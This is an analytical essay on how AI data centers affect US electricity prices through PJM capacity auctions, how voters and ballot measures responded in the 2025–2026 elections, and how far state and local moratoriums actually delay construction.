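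In some regions customers also pay for capacity, a fee that power plants receive for promising to be available when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia, forecasts the peak, normally three years ahead, and holds an auction with a single price to buy enough capacity to cover it. Forecasts of new data centers raise the amount PJM has to buy, and developers can't build power plants fast enough to keep the price down. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, traces the price's rise from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. It has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, even with a temporary cap. The average New Jersey bill rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of these higher capacity prices.

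For a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak, the yearly cost of capacity is

0.003 megawatts × price × 365.

This comes to about $32 a year at the old price and $296 at the 2025/26 price, an increase of $22 a month. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers, according to Utility Dive. At the average price in those auctions, the household's share of the data center charges would be about $13 a month. Much of this is for data centers not yet completed, which accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported.

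New power lines also add to the bill. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 transmission projects approved in seven PJM states in 2024 solely to connect data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities put more than 95 percent of that into general charges that every customer pays.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if Texas connected all 371 of its announced data-center projects, 38.9 GW in total, by 2030. With 2023 weather, household electricity costs from May to October would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges the rest. With weather from other years, the increase would range from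 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How it can lower the bill

Utilities have large fixed costs for poles, wires and power plants, and a data center that buys electricity day and night can help pay for them. Suppose a data center adds C to the cost of running the system and pays the utility R, while everyone else uses Q kilowatt-hours. The price for everyone else changes by

(C − R) ÷ Q.

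If a utility spends $1.5 billion a year to supply 10 billion kilowatt-hours, its customers pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a new data center costs an extra $100 million a year to serve and pays $120 million, the other customers' price falls to 14.8 cents. If the data center negotiates a discount and pays $80 million, their price rises to 15.2 cents. The cost of serving the data center has to include any increase in the wholesale and capacity prices that the utility pays for its existing customers, so the effect on their bills can be very different in PJM than in a region with spare power plants.

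Economists who have studied past prices disagree even about the direction of the effect.

| Study | What it covers | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* | US states, 2015–2024 | Household prices fall about 0.4% for each 10% increase in data center capacity |
| Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?* | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Household prices rise 2.1% after data centers arrive |
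| Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices* | Local utility areas during the AI boom | Local prices rise 4% for one hyperscale facility, and more for households than for businesses |
| University of Southern California study, in NCEA | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Household prices are 0.62% higher for each doubling of capacity |

Companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centers appear to lower prices. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, so the plan helps predict where data centers went without depending on recent electricity prices. But its predictions are fairly weak, and another test based on year-to-year changes found no effect in either direction. The study comes from EPRI, a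 research institute that utilities fund.

The studies that found rate increases contradict each other on which utilities' customers pay more. Meeks and colleagues found increases mostly at investor-owned utilities, where average rates rose by 5.6 percent. The California researchers found no increase at investor-owned utilities and a small one at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Scalera and colleagues concluded that nonprofit ownership may reduce the increase.

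Most of these estimates amount to a few dollars on a $150 monthly bill. But the data in at least three of the four studies end in 2024 or 2025, so they include little or none of the jump in PJM's capacity prices that took effect in June 2025. Analysts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group (2026) found that growing demand in a state has historically accompanied lower prices, but they cite PJM as a sign that this may not last. *US retail electricity rate trends analysis*, DeCourcey and Saraswat's report for the utilities' trade association, makes the same exception for parts of PJM.

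Most Americans blame data centers for more than they have caused so far. Residential electricity rates have risen 33 percent since 2019 (Utility Dive, 2026), but the average price for all customers is only 3 percent higher after inflation. Ratepayers in PJM have much stronger reason to blame data centers, and Texans may too by 2030.

### Making data centers pay for their own power

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for a utility's very large customers. It may require a data center to sign a long contract, post collateral, or pay a minimum bill even if it uses less power than it ordered. The tariff is meant to keep R at or above C in the formula above, and to protect other customers if the data center never opens. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments. The consulting firm E3 (2026) argues that data centers can ease other customers' rates if the tariff and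 the local grid are both suitable.

The industry's best-known promise is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies will build, bring or buy the power they need and pay for all the new infrastructure that delivers it. The pledge has no legal force, as Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* notes.

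Even a company that intended to keep the promise would find it difficult in PJM. A data center can pay for its own lines and still raise the capacity price for everyone, because PJM buys capacity for all its customers in the same auction. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, says the pledge is impossible to meet under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, with a separate auction for those that can't.

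Opposition to data centers rose after the pledge was signed, by about 19 points between February and May in Heatmap's polls. That is weak evidence against the pledge itself, because hardly anyone knew about it. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a policy group's May survey of 1,010 registered voters, found that only 9 percent had heard of the signing. After reading a flattering description, which said the pledge required companies to build their own power plants, 56 percent supported it, but 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding. A House bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had advanced by late July, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

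Published polls don't seem to have tested large-load tariffs by name. In POLITICO's survey, an extra $10 a month on energy bills cut support for a local data center in half, and at $50 almost 60 percent were opposed. But removing the added cost doesn't necessarily win over people who object for other reasons. Sagatelova and Becker (2026), in *What's in It for Me?*, cite a poll by their think tank, Third Way, about data centers that used no water and passed no electricity costs to ratepayers. Even then, 43 percent supported building them in their state and 41 percent were opposed.

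### Facts about water and power

Companies often say that opponents are misinformed. The Rainey Center concluded that opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts" after telling voters that modern data centers recycle their cooling water, sometimes for up to ten years. Afterwards, 37 percent said the information made them more supportive and 6 percent said it made them less supportive.

A better-designed experiment found that comparing a data center's resource use with that of other facilities had almost no effect. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. All of them read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also read that seven golf courses use as much water, and another third read that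 a new aluminum smelter uses as much electricity. More than 60 percent of each group opposed a local data center.

The two results differ partly because the Rainey Center asked people whether a fact had changed their minds, and many will say yes to be agreeable or because the fact sounds like good news. Clark and Halsey compared separate groups, so nobody had to judge whether their own opinion had changed. The information they gave people also conveyed only scale, while the Rainey Center's statement implied that the problem had a solution. News of a solution might do more than a comparison with golf courses, but the Rainey Center's method can't show how much.

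### Paying the neighbors

The University of Virginia researchers described a company that offered every local resident a one-time tax rebate. They asked the 2,642 respondents who didn't already support a data center how large the rebate would have to be for them to support one. The median answer was $10,000, and it rose with income, to $50,000 for households earning more than $150,000. Twenty-two percent would accept only payments above $1 million, and some respondents said nothing could buy their support.

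At $10,000 each, the rebate would cost about $240 million in a median-sized county. That is 3 percent of the $8.2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimated for a typical 200-megawatt training campus, and 0.6 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. If people meant what they said, the rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and bring support to nearly 60 percent. Few other remedies seem likely to gain as much support per dollar.

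But the offer was hypothetical, and people who name a price in a survey may ask for more once they are bargaining with a company. And in a county with a million residents, a rebate of this size would cost $10 billion, more than the campus itself.

Most existing offers are community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises local hiring, infrastructure or payments before it starts to build. Two-thirds of the Rainey Center's respondents would make such agreements compulsory. But a promise alone may not be enough. Most participants in Third Way's online focus group of 100 swing voters were open to a data center if the benefits came, but they expected companies to take the tax breaks and not deliver the jobs. Similar distrust also explained much of the reluctance to pay for future benefits in Jacobs and Matthews' experiment, described in the previous section.

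### Clean power and local revenue

A data center's source of electricity makes a large difference to its support in polls. When Blue Rose asked about an AI data center near the respondent's community, 53 percent supported it and 28 percent opposed it if it ran mainly on wind or solar power. With coal or gas, 31 percent supported it and 47 percent opposed it. Even Trump voters preferred the clean version, by 50 to 41 percent. Blue Rose did the poll for a climate coalition, and its question left out the cost and reliability of either source, so the 22-point difference in support may be larger than it would be for a real project.

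This preference conflicts with the quickest way to keep the pledge, which is to build new gas plants beside the data centers. In the Texas model, doing so cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, but gas is the kind of power that neighbors like least. In Memphis, xAI's gas turbines led the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to sue and residents to start monitoring the air themselves.

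Local tax revenue persuades relatively few people. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of supporters of data centers mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. Blue Rose asked people to choose between two descriptions of data centers' effect on local taxes. Sixteen percent chose the view that data centers pay for schools and roads and lower residents' tax bills, while 49 percent chose the view that tax breaks leave the community with too little in return. Many states do offer such breaks, so the second view has some basis.

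Revenue seems to persuade officials more than residents, since officials have to balance a budget. Clark and Halsey note that counties that welcome data centers usually give fiscal reasons, and that Goochland County in Virginia created a special zone to avoid fights over approval. Residents can be won over too. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in 2026 because it made no exception for one project that had strong local support. In POLITICO's poll, 53 percent of people living within a mile of a data center would support another, compared with 31 percent of those at least 20 miles away. But people near existing sites are more likely to live in cities, so the poll can't show whether living near a data center raises support or whether companies built in places where support was already higher.

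## What did US voters do about it in 2025 and 2026?

Georgia's voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which decides how much the state's largest utility, Georgia Power, can charge. On November 4, 2025, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, each won more than 60 percent of the vote against a Republican incumbent. Both had campaigned against high electricity bills and argued that households might have to pay for power plants meant for data centers. They were the first Democrats to win a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006.

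Bills in Georgia had also risen for other reasons, especially the cost of two new nuclear reactors, so the result isn't clear evidence that voters were rejecting data centers. New Jersey voted on the same day, and CBS News (2025) found in its exit poll that people who called electricity a major problem preferred the Republican candidate for governor, who lost. Republicans held every seat on Georgia's commission, while New Jersey had a Democratic governor, so high bills may simply hurt whichever party is in charge.

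The Georgia vote did not slow construction at first. In December, before the new members took their seats, the commission approved about 10 GW of new power supply, mostly for data centers. But Democrats began to unite around the issue around then, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. By the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, candidates in several states had made it central to their campaigns.

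### The local ballot measures

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 local measures about data centers in ten states on November 3. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. More than half of the measures were in Ohio.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 |
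| Banned large ones, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Applied zoning rules to land that had none | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 |
| Refused to open particular sites or endorse a developer's terms | 6 |
| Expressed opposition, or declined to express support, in an advisory vote | 9 |

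The nine advisory votes have no legal force. Many of the other measures apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, and The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes such measures as targeted rather than categorical. That threshold makes little difference for frontier AI, because a typical training campus draws about 200 megawatts. State law also protects many projects that already have approval.

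Other published totals differ. Another tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), covers 45 measures, of which 44 went against data centers. In Slade, Stockton and colleagues' *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, the advocacy group More Perfect Union gives two incompatible results, "all but one" of 47 and 44 of 47. The group may have combined two sources, since 47 is also Ballotpedia's total for the whole year and 44 is Redbud's count of data center defeats on November 3.

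As of November 13, voters had decided against data centers on 46 of 47 measures in 2026, according to Ballotpedia (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The 46 include all six measures decided earlier in the year. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures that help a developer, bringing the count to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, vote later in December.

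These towns are not a random sample, because a town where few people object has no reason to hold a vote. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures. Some opponents also failed to get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and that a judge blocked a referendum in Independence, Missouri. Ohio campaigners wanted to write a 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution, but only local measures reached the November ballot.

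Even so, the towns that voted don't seem unusually hostile. About 77 percent of their roughly 266,000 votes went against data centers, and 76 percent of voters in NBC News' national exit poll said they would oppose a new one in their community.

### Two towns that sided with data centers

The developer Applied Digital is building a $3 billion data center in Harwood, North Dakota, which has about 900 residents. Construction began less than a month after residents heard of the project. Michael Swartz, a software engineer, then gathered signatures for a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* notes that the measure would have applied only to future projects, not the existing one.

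The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. A councilman feared that Applied Digital would respond by removing its site from the town's boundaries, which would deprive the town of the tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026). Blueconomy's *Harwood, l'unica città americana che ha detto sì ai data center* puts the expected property tax at $1.65 million a year, which is about $1,800 per resident and six times what the town collected in 2024. One resident accepted the project after the local electric cooperative told him it would not raise bills. Swartz also blamed the official description on the ballot, and said he would have voted no himself after reading it.

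In Clarksville, Arkansas, about 65 percent of voters approved both up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center by the developer Serverfarm and a 65 percent cut in its property tax for 30 years. Serverfarm, not the town, must repay the bonds. WKNO's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026) reports that only about 1,000 people voted and that construction had already begun.

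In both towns, then, people were voting on the terms of a data center that was coming anyway. Residents who would have rejected a proposed data center may prefer to take the money once it is being built. Two small towns are too few to prove this, but it would help explain why they voted so differently from the rest.

### Did data centers change who won?

NBC News asked voters how much each of five issues mattered to their vote for Congress. AI and data centers were a crucial factor for 23 percent and a major factor for another 33 percent. The combined 56 percent was the lowest of the five, compared with 90 percent for government corruption and 89 percent for the cost of living, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

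These answers don't show which issue decided anyone's vote, because a voter could call all five issues crucial, and a Democrat who would never consider voting Republican could sincerely call data centers crucial. An issue can change a result only by making people switch candidates or vote when they would have stayed home. If a fraction q of voters switches from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 2q, because one candidate loses each of those votes and the other gains it.

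The Democrat Sherrod Brown won the Ohio Senate race by 50 to 45.1 percent, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). For data centers to account for his lead, about 2.5 percent of voters would have had to switch to him because of the issue. If 23 percent of Ohio voters called the issue crucial, matching the national share, about one in nine of them would have had to switch. The exit poll can't show whether that many did or far fewer, such as one in fifty.

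Other surveys give some evidence of whether opposition to data centers affected votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers voted Democratic, but most Republicans also opposed a local data center and largely voted Republican anyway. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 percent. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that a link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against President Trump first, and then against data centers because he kept praising them.

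In June 2026 the president of Utah's Senate, Stuart Adams, lost his Republican primary by 43 to 34 percent after championing Stratos, a proposed AI campus of up to 9 GW. Two county commissioners who backed the project also lost. National anger at Republicans can't easily explain those defeats, since all the candidates in a primary belong to one party. Opposition to a specific project can therefore probably end a political career, but it is harder to show that it swung a statewide race.

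### The Ohio Senate race

Brown spent millions of dollars on ads that called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio." He blamed Husted, a former lieutenant governor, for tax breaks and rising electricity rates. Husted had said in February that data centers should produce their own electricity and recycle their water. After the ads began, he proposed a bill to encourage states to make companies pay for their own power, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried about Ohio's U.S. Senate*.

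In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, warned leading AI companies in a private memo that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians "will not go near the next one" (Isenstadt, 2026, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*). The committee wanted the companies to explain to Ohioans who benefits, who pays and why a community should want a data center. It said a political campaign couldn't repair the image of a whole industry.

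The committee had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted the industry's help in a difficult race. Public polls give its account less support. PJ Media's *Data Center Resistance Risks Ohio Senate Race, Warns Internal GOP Memo* (2026) notes that Fox News had Brown ahead by 8 points in both June and August. He spent much of the summer on the data center ads, but they didn't visibly increase his lead, and he won by about 5 points. The ads may still have kept his lead from shrinking sooner.

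### The Texas governor's race

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the epicenter of AI development. By July 2026 he talked about "pushing back" against data centers in neighborhoods, and in September he paused new permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a ploy to save his job. She promised an immediate moratorium, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a say for local communities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) adds that she wanted to require union labor and forbid non-disclosure agreements.

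Hinojosa won, the first Democrat to do so since 1990. No major candidate still defended unrestricted construction, so her victory doesn't show how many voters would have rejected one who did. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thinks Abbott might have done better if he had taken an earlier and stronger stand, but doubts it would have won him the election, given the size of his defeat.

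### The national wave

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not gained ground in any chamber. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Most voters in its exit poll said his tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran was the wrong decision. Gasoline cost $4.14 a gallon, a record for an election day, according to HotAir's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026).

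Even Garofalo (2026), a critic of corporate subsidies, points out in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party all predicted a Democratic victory. A victory that broad would have put some opponents of data centers in office whatever they had said about AI. The exit polls don't support the investment strategist Aidan Yao's view, reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

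### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and their investors backed different sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. In Ohio, AI firms put millions of dollars into races on both sides, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

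The largest donor was Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. He spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one person in one election cycle. Slade and colleagues report that about $224 million of it went to Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost. These losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Musk has many interests besides AI and mostly backed Republicans in a very bad year for them.

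The ballot measures are better evidence of how spending affects votes. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. That figure is rough and comes from an interested party, but if it is close, the spending achieved almost nothing. Serverfarm may have done better in Clarksville, where it opened a local office and donated $150,000 to the school district, or about $150 for each person who voted. Debra Hobbs, who helped to force the vote there, believes this won people over.

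Companies can easily afford to try again. Musk's $474 million is less than 0.1 percent of Goldman Sachs' estimate of American AI investment in 2026.

### Stopping construction or charging for it

More Perfect Union counts at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who ran on a federal moratorium, which is less than a tenth of Congress, and six winning governors who supported a moratorium. Its count may be too high, since it includes Brown, whose best-known ads and interviews were about tax breaks and electricity rates. Broadband Breakfast reports that Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, supports a statewide moratorium, but HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* describes a campaign for more accountability from developers. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports both a moratorium and stricter rules.

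The two promises would affect AI spending very differently. A rule that doubled the cost of extra power supply would add only about 5 percent to the total cost of a training campus, and most companies would probably pay it, whereas a moratorium would stop a project no matter how much the company was willing to pay.

In practice the positions are closer than they sound, because most of the moratoriums would end once legislators passed new rules. The Republican committee's proposal could also be strict. It recommended that candidates support data centers only where residents approve them in a local vote and the companies pay for their own power and water. If other towns voted as those in 2026 did, the local vote requirement would block most new projects. The committee claimed that voters overwhelmingly preferred this position to a Democrat who would stop all construction and "cause America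 to lose the AI race to China," but that wording favors the committee's position.

### After the election

Hinojosa takes office in January. She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects with existing approvals, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. She can probably extend Abbott's pause on her own, but she needs the legislature to end tax breaks, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate. Most of its members have signed on to a bill that would set rules for cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax abatements starting in September 2027. In Arkansas, a Republican senator filed a bill on December 2 to make data centers pay the full cost of their power.

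New Mexico may go further. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large data centers by executive order on her first day, until the state has rules for them. When four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival." KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that Democrats are now discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, and that a few want a permanent ban. Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee and was an early supporter of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, now supports a moratorium too. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four legislators who proposed it in July, worries that supporters like him will use the moratorium to weaken the rules that follow.

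## Does opposition stop data centers from being built?

Opponents of data centers won nearly every local vote in 2026, yet forecasters expect companies to open far more capacity in 2027 than in any earlier year. Two organizations seem to disagree about the opposition's effect. Data Center Watch, which follows local campaigns, counts hundreds of billions of dollars in blocked or delayed projects. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells construction forecasts to investors and suppliers, finds that local moratoriums have delayed very little.

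### Two counts of the same backlash

Data Center Watch adds up the value of projects that stalled or were canceled amid local opposition. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. Its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) puts the total at $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone, and its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion, from at least 75 projects, for the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives a lower total for the second quarter of 2026, but it describes the whole $68 billion as blocked, so part of the fall may come from leaving out delays.

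SemiAnalysis instead started with the restrictions, collecting more than 400 local measures in 17 states and checking each one in force against the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that about 20 GW of planned capacity was in places with a local moratorium, but only about 1.5 GW was likely to open late because of one. New York's statewide pause was likely to delay another 0.8 GW. The three delayed projects total 2.3 GW, about 6 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open nationwide in 2027.

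Part of the contrast arises because one figure is in dollars and the other is in gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt with its computing equipment, or $13 billion for the building and extra power supply alone. So $130 billion of projects could represent 3 to 10 GW, depending on what developers include in their announced prices. Even the low end exceeds 2.3 GW, and the $130 billion covers only one quarter.

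Most of the remaining difference comes from which projects each organization counts. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis take a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits. They say that residents often defeat projects that exist only on paper but rarely slow one that is financed and under way. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on it. If neighbors had defeated Data City, a tracker that relied on the announcement could have recorded a loss of $205 billion.

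Developers also propose more sites than they need. By August 2026, large users had asked to connect about 474 GW to the main Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026). About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of Texas demand as phantom in the spring, when the queue was somewhat shorter. Reason also reports that when the utility Exelon introduced rules to filter out unserious applicants, its expected data center load fell by 40 percent.

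Opposition can even lengthen the queue. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, an analyst's note published through the energy research firm Enverus, expects developers to keep more backup sites as approvals become less certain. Suppose a developer needs n sites and a fraction p of its proposals succeed. It has to propose n ÷ p sites, and it loses

n × (1 − p) ÷ p

of them. A developer that needs five sites and succeeds half the time proposes ten and loses five. If opposition cuts its success rate to one in three, it proposes fifteen and loses ten. Opponents have then defeated twice as many projects, and the developer still builds five data centers.

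SemiAnalysis's 2.3 GW figure has a different weakness, because it covers only moratoriums. It leaves out projects lost when a county board refuses to rezone a farm or a developer gives up before the vote. Knuhtsen and colleagues think such losses hardly matter, since nearly all the projects were at an early stage. That is a good argument about 2026 and 2027. But a data center can take more than four years to go from land purchase to opening, so a site refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2028 or later.

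### Why a moratorium usually misses

A local moratorium almost always stops a government from accepting new applications, but it doesn't revoke approvals that a developer already has. According to Tom's Hardware, a moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's land and use, is in force when the project needs approval, and leaves the developer no way around it. The project must also not already face a longer delay from something else, such as a lawsuit or a late transformer.

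A local moratorium doesn't always stop data centers from being built. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a study of local pauses, counted 34 Michigan communities with a data center moratorium by April. SemiAnalysis later counted 45 moratoriums in the state and found that they affected essentially none of the capacity in its forecast. One Google campus in Michigan is on industrial land that already had the right zoning. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium doesn't apply to a data center planned by SpaceX because the city removed the land from its limits.

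A Pennsylvania township had more success by adopting its pause before the developer, NorthPoint, had applied for a special exception to the zoning rules. The pause pushed local approval into 2027, but NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

These checks can miss deterrence, because a company that avoids a hostile county never files anything there. The Economist's Archie Hall, cited by Tom's Hardware, considers deterrence the larger risk, though he guesses that it affects where companies build more than whether they build.

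### What the states did

A state can do much more than a township, because it issues environmental permits and oversees the grid. In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill set a threshold of 20 megawatts and would have lasted until November 2027, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). The governor vetoed it because it made no exception for one popular project. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss the episode because Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned. But the popular project presumably exceeded 20 megawatts, since it needed an exception, so their figure probably leaves out projects they consider too uncertain.

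New York went further on July 14. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered that proposed hyperscale AI data centers get no permits until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). Her order headed off a stricter bill that the legislature had passed in June. The order covers environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts and above, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit*, an article by the cooling company Iceotope.

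Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, canceled a land sale for a data center in Salem on July 30. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that on October 9 the state expanded an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Pennsylvania has no statewide pause, although Tom's Hardware names it as another state that acted that summer. One Pennsylvania measure, H.B. 1834, would make data centers pay rather than delay them. SemiAnalysis considers laws of this kind more important than moratoriums, because moratoriums expire.

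### Texas

Texas matters most, since Barkin and colleagues expect it to provide almost 30 percent of the American capacity added in 2028. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT, which runs about 90 percent of the state's grid, to hold new large connections until it had audited the data centers requesting them. The order put about 300 large projects at risk of delay but didn't cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

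Some experts doubted that the order would achieve much. Beth Garza, a former independent monitor of ERCOT, questioned whether the state could enforce it without new laws (HPPR, *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session*, 2026). Kearl argues that half of the information Abbott demanded was already part of ERCOT's normal grid study (*Texas Data Center Moratorium*). But the federal Energy Information Administration lowered its forecast of Texas electricity demand because of the pause (Semafor, *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout*, 2026).

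A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection could avoid the August order. Abbott closed that gap on September 21, when he directed the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest of several escalating steps before the election. The order had no fixed end date (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). It was close to the strict state moratorium, covering even off-grid projects, that one of the SemiAnalysis researchers had said would worry the firm.

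The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The regulator resumed its reviews on November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost the election. ERCOT's separate hold on large connections, in place since August, still depends on an audit report due by December 10 and a meeting of the state utility commission on December 17. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and would have to restart the permit pause to keep her promise of a moratorium.

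### How much capacity the pauses could delay

The consultancy Rystad Energy has published the most detailed forecast since the midterms. Companies have announced 300 GW of American data centers for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad expects 121 GW to be built. Rystad counts a project as delayed if it starts up at least three months late.

In Rystad's main case, Hinojosa's new pause lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, and about 3 GW of capacity is delayed. If Texas has no new pause, about 1 GW is delayed nationwide. If pauses last another year, more than 10 GW is delayed, and the country has about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. Rystad assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If they take six to eight months, the delay in the main case rises to about 7 GW, so slow approvals could delay more capacity than the pause itself.

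The effects are small mainly because so much construction has already started. About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is under construction or has a roof, and only 16 percent of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to open still needs approval. Developers can also apply early for the stormwater permits they need before clearing land. But data centers that make up about half of the planned capacity in Texas will generate some or all of their own power, and air permits for their power plants usually take longer than the two months before Hinojosa takes office.

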